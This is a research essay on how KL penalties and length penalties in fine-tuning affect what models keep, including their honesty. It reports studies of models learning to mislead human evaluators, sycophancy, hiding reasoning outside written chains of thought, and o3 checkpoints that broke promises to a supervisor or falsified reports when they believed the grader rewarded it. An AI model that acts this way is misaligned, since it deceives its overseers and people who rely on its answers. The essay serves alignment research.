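
### Running time and the length of written reasoning

None of the usual limits on change replaces ARC's penalty on running time, because a standard network does about the same amount of computation for each token whichever reporter it contains. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can run within a single token, but it does not penalize slower procedures that fit. This limit would rule out a human simulator only if simulating a person exceeded it and translating did not.

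Models that reason in writing can use more computation by writing more, so their running time shows in the length of the text. A KL penalty does not measure that length. Long reasoning adds nothing to the penalty if the reference model would have written it anyway. If each of 1,000 tokens adds 0.001 nats, the total is 1 nat, the same as for 10 tokens that add 0.1 nats each.

A length penalty, which developers use to save time and money, comes closer to what ARC had in mind because it reduces the reward for each additional token or step. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several versions on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. A penalty on the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt accuracy on difficult competition problems, probably because these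 need long reasoning. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens per answer. The paper's own method, which penalises some steps more than others, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

It is unclear whether a per-token penalty would favour honesty. Suppose an honest reporter writes 600 tokens to work out whether the diamond is real, while a human simulator writes 100 tokens noting that the footage looks normal. If raters accept both answers, a penalty of 0.0005 per token leaves the simulator's reward 0.25 higher. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds in the simulator's favour by e^2.5, or about 12. The per-token penalty would favour the honest reporter if it could look up the answer and the simulator had to think at length about what a person would notice. ARC's speed penalty depended on the same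 comparison of how much work each reporter has to do.

An assistant can also avoid the penalty by doing more of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down. Its written reasoning then becomes a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. The 25% reduction in tokens at equal accuracy could come from this or from leaving out steps the model did not need, and accuracy alone does not show which. Faithfulness would have to be tested separately, for example by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it when the hint changes its answer.

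If a length penalty trains a human simulator to reason about what raters would believe without writing it out, its text may come to match an honest reporter's. A KL penalty would then be the same for both.

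## Evidence on what KL penalties preserve in practice

Most research on KL divergence in fine-tuning is about forgetting or the exploitation of errors in a reward model, and few of the experiments measure honesty directly. But the experiments do show what a model keeps when it stays close to its reference model, which matters if the reference model is honest. They also show what a reward can still change under a KL penalty.

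### Forgetting

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much of this forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, one task at a time. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-weight robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulation. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward marked only success or failure, and they used no KL penalty.

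The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each model's performance on the new task with its performance on old ones. For the language models, the old tasks were six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and tests of common sense, programming and instruction following. For the robot, they were opening and closing drawers. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised training. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss on the old tasks.

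To find the cause, Shenfeld's team used ParityMNIST, a task small enough to train to convergence many times. The network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so "8" is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They pretrained a small network on this task and on recognising clothes, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. With reinforcement learning, the network could settle on any correct answers, while supervised training required it to reproduce one arbitrary choice among them.

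Forgetting followed a single curve when they plotted it against the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task. The curve was the same for both training methods and for two different sets of arbitrary labels. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on ParityMNIST, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. On ParityMNIST, other measures of change did worse:

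| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Squared change in activations | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

In some runs the weights changed a lot but the model forgot little, and in others the reverse happened. This counts against using weight distance as a general measure of how much of a model's behaviour survives. The Fisher-weighted distance should approximate the KL for small changes, but the team computed it on inputs from the old task, and the changes may not have been small.

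If KL divergence determines how much a network forgets, supervised training should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the divergence low. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by working out which labels would make the network fully accurate with the least divergence. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 10% and "9" 30%. The closest fully accurate distribution drops "9" and keeps the ratio between the two correct answers, giving "4" 86% and "8" 14%. Supervised training on such labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers the model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

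Reinforcement learning finds solutions with low KL divergence from the starting model because it samples from the model it is training. On the chemistry questions, the team compared two methods that sample from the model with two that use fixed examples. One method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. Both sampling methods stayed closer to the starting model, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

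A proof for right-or-wrong rewards supports this explanation. Sampling from a model and keeping only the accepted answers gives the distribution closest to the original model, measured by reverse KL, of all distributions that contain only accepted answers. Shenfeld's team proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest such distribution that the model can represent.

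This is a problem for honesty because reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can keep the same odds against the true answer as training with one. In the earlier example, the reference model favours the expected answer over the true one by 15 to 1, and raters accept both. The closest policy that gives only accepted answers keeps those odds. Its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.32), or about 1.1 nats, because the reference model gives one of the two answers 32% of the time.

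The rarer of two equally rewarded answers may even become less likely relative to the other, because exact gradient ascent favours the more common one, as in the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues. Shenfeld's proof instead describes training as alternately reweighting the answers by reward and refitting the model to them, and the rarer answer doesn't catch up on that account either.

### How strong the penalty has to be

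Supervised fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested adding one in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained low-rank adapters on Qwen 2.5 assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using 1,000 examples for each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. In some runs they also mixed in replay, which here meant ordinary web text that the model had to predict as in pretraining.

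The table gives averages over the four model sizes. Forgetting is the drop in average score on the six benchmarks Shenfeld's team used. Gain is the improvement on the new task, measured by similarity to a reference answer. Scores are on 100-point scales. Replay means one web text per training example.

| β | Forgetting, no replay | Gain, no replay | Forgetting, replay | Gain, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
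| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the model forgot nothing but learned little. With β at 0.001, it learned slightly more than it did without a penalty and forgot roughly half as much. These β values are not comparable with those used in reinforcement learning, where the penalty is weighed against a reward instead of a supervised loss.

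The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the models, but without a penalty or replay the largest model still lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the smallest model's score before training. Restricting training to a few added weights therefore did little to limit the change in behaviour.

Riemer and colleagues attribute part of the advantage that *RL's Razor* reports for reinforcement learning to KL regularisation, but the runs in *RL's Razor* had no explicit KL penalty. Riemer and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence that a penalty reduces forgetting.

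Replay may have a side effect on honesty. It keeps training the model to predict what people write, so it should also maintain the procedure that a human simulator could reuse.

### Behaviour that does not survive later training

A developer who makes a model honest also has to keep it honest during later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied the same problem for safety training. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to teach models to refuse harmful requests while helping with harmless ones. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics without any penalty, using a wide range of learning rates.

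Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from the safety-trained version. At a divergence of about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed. That is 60 nats for a 200-token answer, far more than the limits of 10 and 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Larger models lost less, whereas Riemer's team found that larger models forgot more. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on the training or on what researchers measure.

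Sabbaghi's team then changed the first stage to prepare the model for later training. Their method, FRPO, tries to maximise the lowest reward that any policy within a certain KL divergence of the model could receive. For each prompt, this leads to the objective

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward and a smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With λ at 0.2, however, the first term is 0.8 for the steady model and only 0.45 for the other, so FRPO prefers the steady one. A small later change could make the other model's bad answers much more common.

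Models trained with ordinary GRPO and with FRPO both started at 73% on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark. After supervised fine-tuning on programming with low-rank adapters, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model to 64.5%, while their programming scores were nearly equal. In the safety experiments, FRPO models also kept more of their safety than GRPO models at similar KL divergences. What survives fine-tuning therefore depends on how the model first learned a behaviour as well as on the KL divergence.

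Reducing β in the first stage helped FRPO because it let the model move further from its original reference model to find a more stable solution. A tighter limit on change at one stage can leave a behaviour more fragile at the next. FRPO might help to preserve honesty, but only if the developer has a reward that is higher for honest answers. On questions that nobody can check, FRPO would instead make whatever the raters approve of more robust.

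### When the reference model is usually wrong

A KL penalty also preserves a reference model's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how many remain when a checker can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Let q be the probability that the reference model answers correctly, and suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0. With the usual reverse KL, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), so its probability of being correct is

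Z = 1 / (1 + [(1 − q)/q]·e^(−1/β))

With a forward KL it is

Z = [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

Whenever q is less than 1, both values are below 1 at any positive β. For a reference model that is right 2% of the time, they are:

| β | Correct under reverse KL | Correct under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 71% |
| 1 | 5% | 14% |

At β = 0.1, the reverse KL leaves almost no gap, so the theorem matters mainly for stronger penalties. The theorem also describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

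The paper proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL, which compares the two models only on their correct answers. It preserves the relative frequencies of different correct answers but does not penalise the model for being correct more often. Its optimum is a model that is always correct and gives the different correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

For honest answering, however, "correct" means whatever the checker accepts. If raters accept both "safe" and "stolen", CoKL counts both as correct and preserves the reference model's odds between them. It therefore removes the constraint only for mistakes the checker can recognise.

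In the experiments, three Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. The table shows how much of their mathematical ability they kept. A score of 100 means they lost none during chat training, and 0 means they lost as much as they did without a KL penalty. CoKL's coefficient was 1.

| Weights in the model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68 | 71 | 72 |
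| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 | 75 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 | 46 |

In the largest model, the usual reverse KL penalty more than quadrupled the average loss compared with using no penalty. The forward KL penalty did better at every model size, perhaps because it heavily penalises a model for abandoning answers the reference model often gives. A developer cannot assume any KL penalty will preserve a particular ability, even one that is easy to test.

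### The penalty as early stopping

Preference training also needs protection from errors in the reward model, which only approximates people's judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these errors by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and scored the result with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

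For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_init)

Here π_init is the model before reinforcement learning, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements.

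Gao's team set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of reinforcement-learning experiments. In that set, they varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as early stopping would. For a given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

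If this result holds more widely, a KL penalty mainly determines how far a model moves along a path set by the reward and the starting model. The penalty would then help if the model learned honesty before it learned to please raters, but not if the order were reversed.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of only about 6 nats, while reinforcement learning needs far more for a similar improvement. Gao's team also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. Learning to tell raters what they expect on a few subjects could be such a change.

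The gold model stands in for the raters, so these experiments measure how far the reward model departs from the raters' judgement. If the raters are mistaken, the gold score can keep rising while the answers become less true. Gao and colleagues say their setting leaves out raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

### Approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this gap between what people approve of and what is correct. They trained two models with seven billion weights each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of answers to such questions. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people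 checking programs tended to write a few simple tests of their own.

They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. They checked the judgments of answers against an answer key from people without a time limit, and the judgments of programs against a much larger set of tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
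|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. When Wen's team rewarded correctness, it rose more, and people's tendency to accept wrong answers grew much less. The starting models were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

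Wen and colleagues used PPO "following common RLHF practices", so a KL penalty of ordinary strength was probably active. If so, it did not prevent training from increasing approval without increasing correctness, but the experiment can't show whether a stronger penalty would have. They also did not establish that the models knew the right answers when they gave wrong ones, so the results don't show that the models concealed what they knew.

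Sycophancy is a simpler case, because the formula for the KL-penalised optimum predicts when preference training will amplify it. If s is 1 for an answer that gives in to the user and 0 otherwise, then

d E[s] / d(1/β) = Cov(s, r)

where the covariance is over the answers of the optimal model at that β. Weakening the penalty increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers earn more reward on average, and reduces it if they earn less. Suppose the reference model accepts a user's false claim 30% of the time, and accepting it earns 0.1 more reward than correcting it:

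| β | How often the optimal model accepts the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

If raters reward agreement, a KL penalty can limit the resulting increase in sycophancy but cannot reverse it. If they reward corrections instead, a weaker penalty makes the model more honest. This may partly explain why Yao and colleagues, and Huang and Cai, found that post-training sometimes increased sycophancy in open models and sometimes reduced it. The raters' preferences could have differed between models, although neither study measured this.

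A strong penalty is most useful when the reference model is already honest and the reward is not entirely reliable. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that in on-policy training, which samples answers from the model being trained, a strong enough KL penalty to an honest reference model was associated with honest policies. ELK would still require a way to obtain a reference model that is honest about things nobody can check.

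### Learning what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, the counterpart of a human simulator is a model that predicts what its grader will accept. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves the same as one that does what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

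One experiment used two copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, so a model can't learn how to behave by copying an AI in them. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences influence the model more.

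The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
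|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest when it believed that honesty earned reward, and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The effect also appeared in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four saved versions, the model came to side more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

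Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better, and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. But the evidence comes from one training run, and teaching a model new beliefs may change it in other ways. The documents also made honesty more prominent, which may be why both early copies broke the promise much less often than the original early version.

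These results partly support the idea that stopping early preserves a model that cares less about its grader, but they do not show that a KL penalty would do the same. The paper does not report whether a KL penalty was active during the o3 run, so the trend could have developed with or without one.

The promise test also differs from the vault because breaking a promise is an action, and it need not involve any fact that the supervisor can't check. The closer parallel is a model that reports the diamond missing only when it believes its grader rewards such reports. It could pass every honesty test in training and still tell people what they expect once it believed the grader had changed.

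### Whether developers still use a KL penalty

In August 2026, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* still described KL regularisation as standard in preference training and in reinforcement learning with automatic checks. But it also cited methods that remove the penalty to encourage exploration, including DAPO, an open-source reinforcement-learning system from 2025, and SimpleTIR, which trains models to use tools over several turns. Research teams also differ, as Sabbaghi's team kept the penalty and Shenfeld's team left it out. The largest companies rarely publish this setting for their own assistants, so it is hard to know how common the penalty is in the training that matters most.

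Without a KL penalty, PPO and GRPO still restrict each update, but relative to a recent version of the model rather than the original. Gao's team found that without a penalty, divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that continued, a run ten times as long would end with about a hundred times the divergence. Sampling from the model still favours answers it already gives, but this sets no fixed limit on the total change.

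Omitting the KL penalty matters most when the grader has a small but consistent bias. Suppose the expected answer earns 0.01 more reward than the true one. With β at 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving the expected answer rise by about 11% (a factor of e^0.1). Without a penalty, the optimal model never gives the true answer, and training can keep moving towards that optimum for as long as it runs. This is less of a concern on mathematics problems with a reliable checker, because the expected answer and the true one are usually the same.

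The order of training stages matters too. A developer may use no KL penalty while training a model to reason, then add one for preference training, with the reasoning model as the reference. If the first stage has taught the model to follow its grader, the penalty helps preserve that habit.
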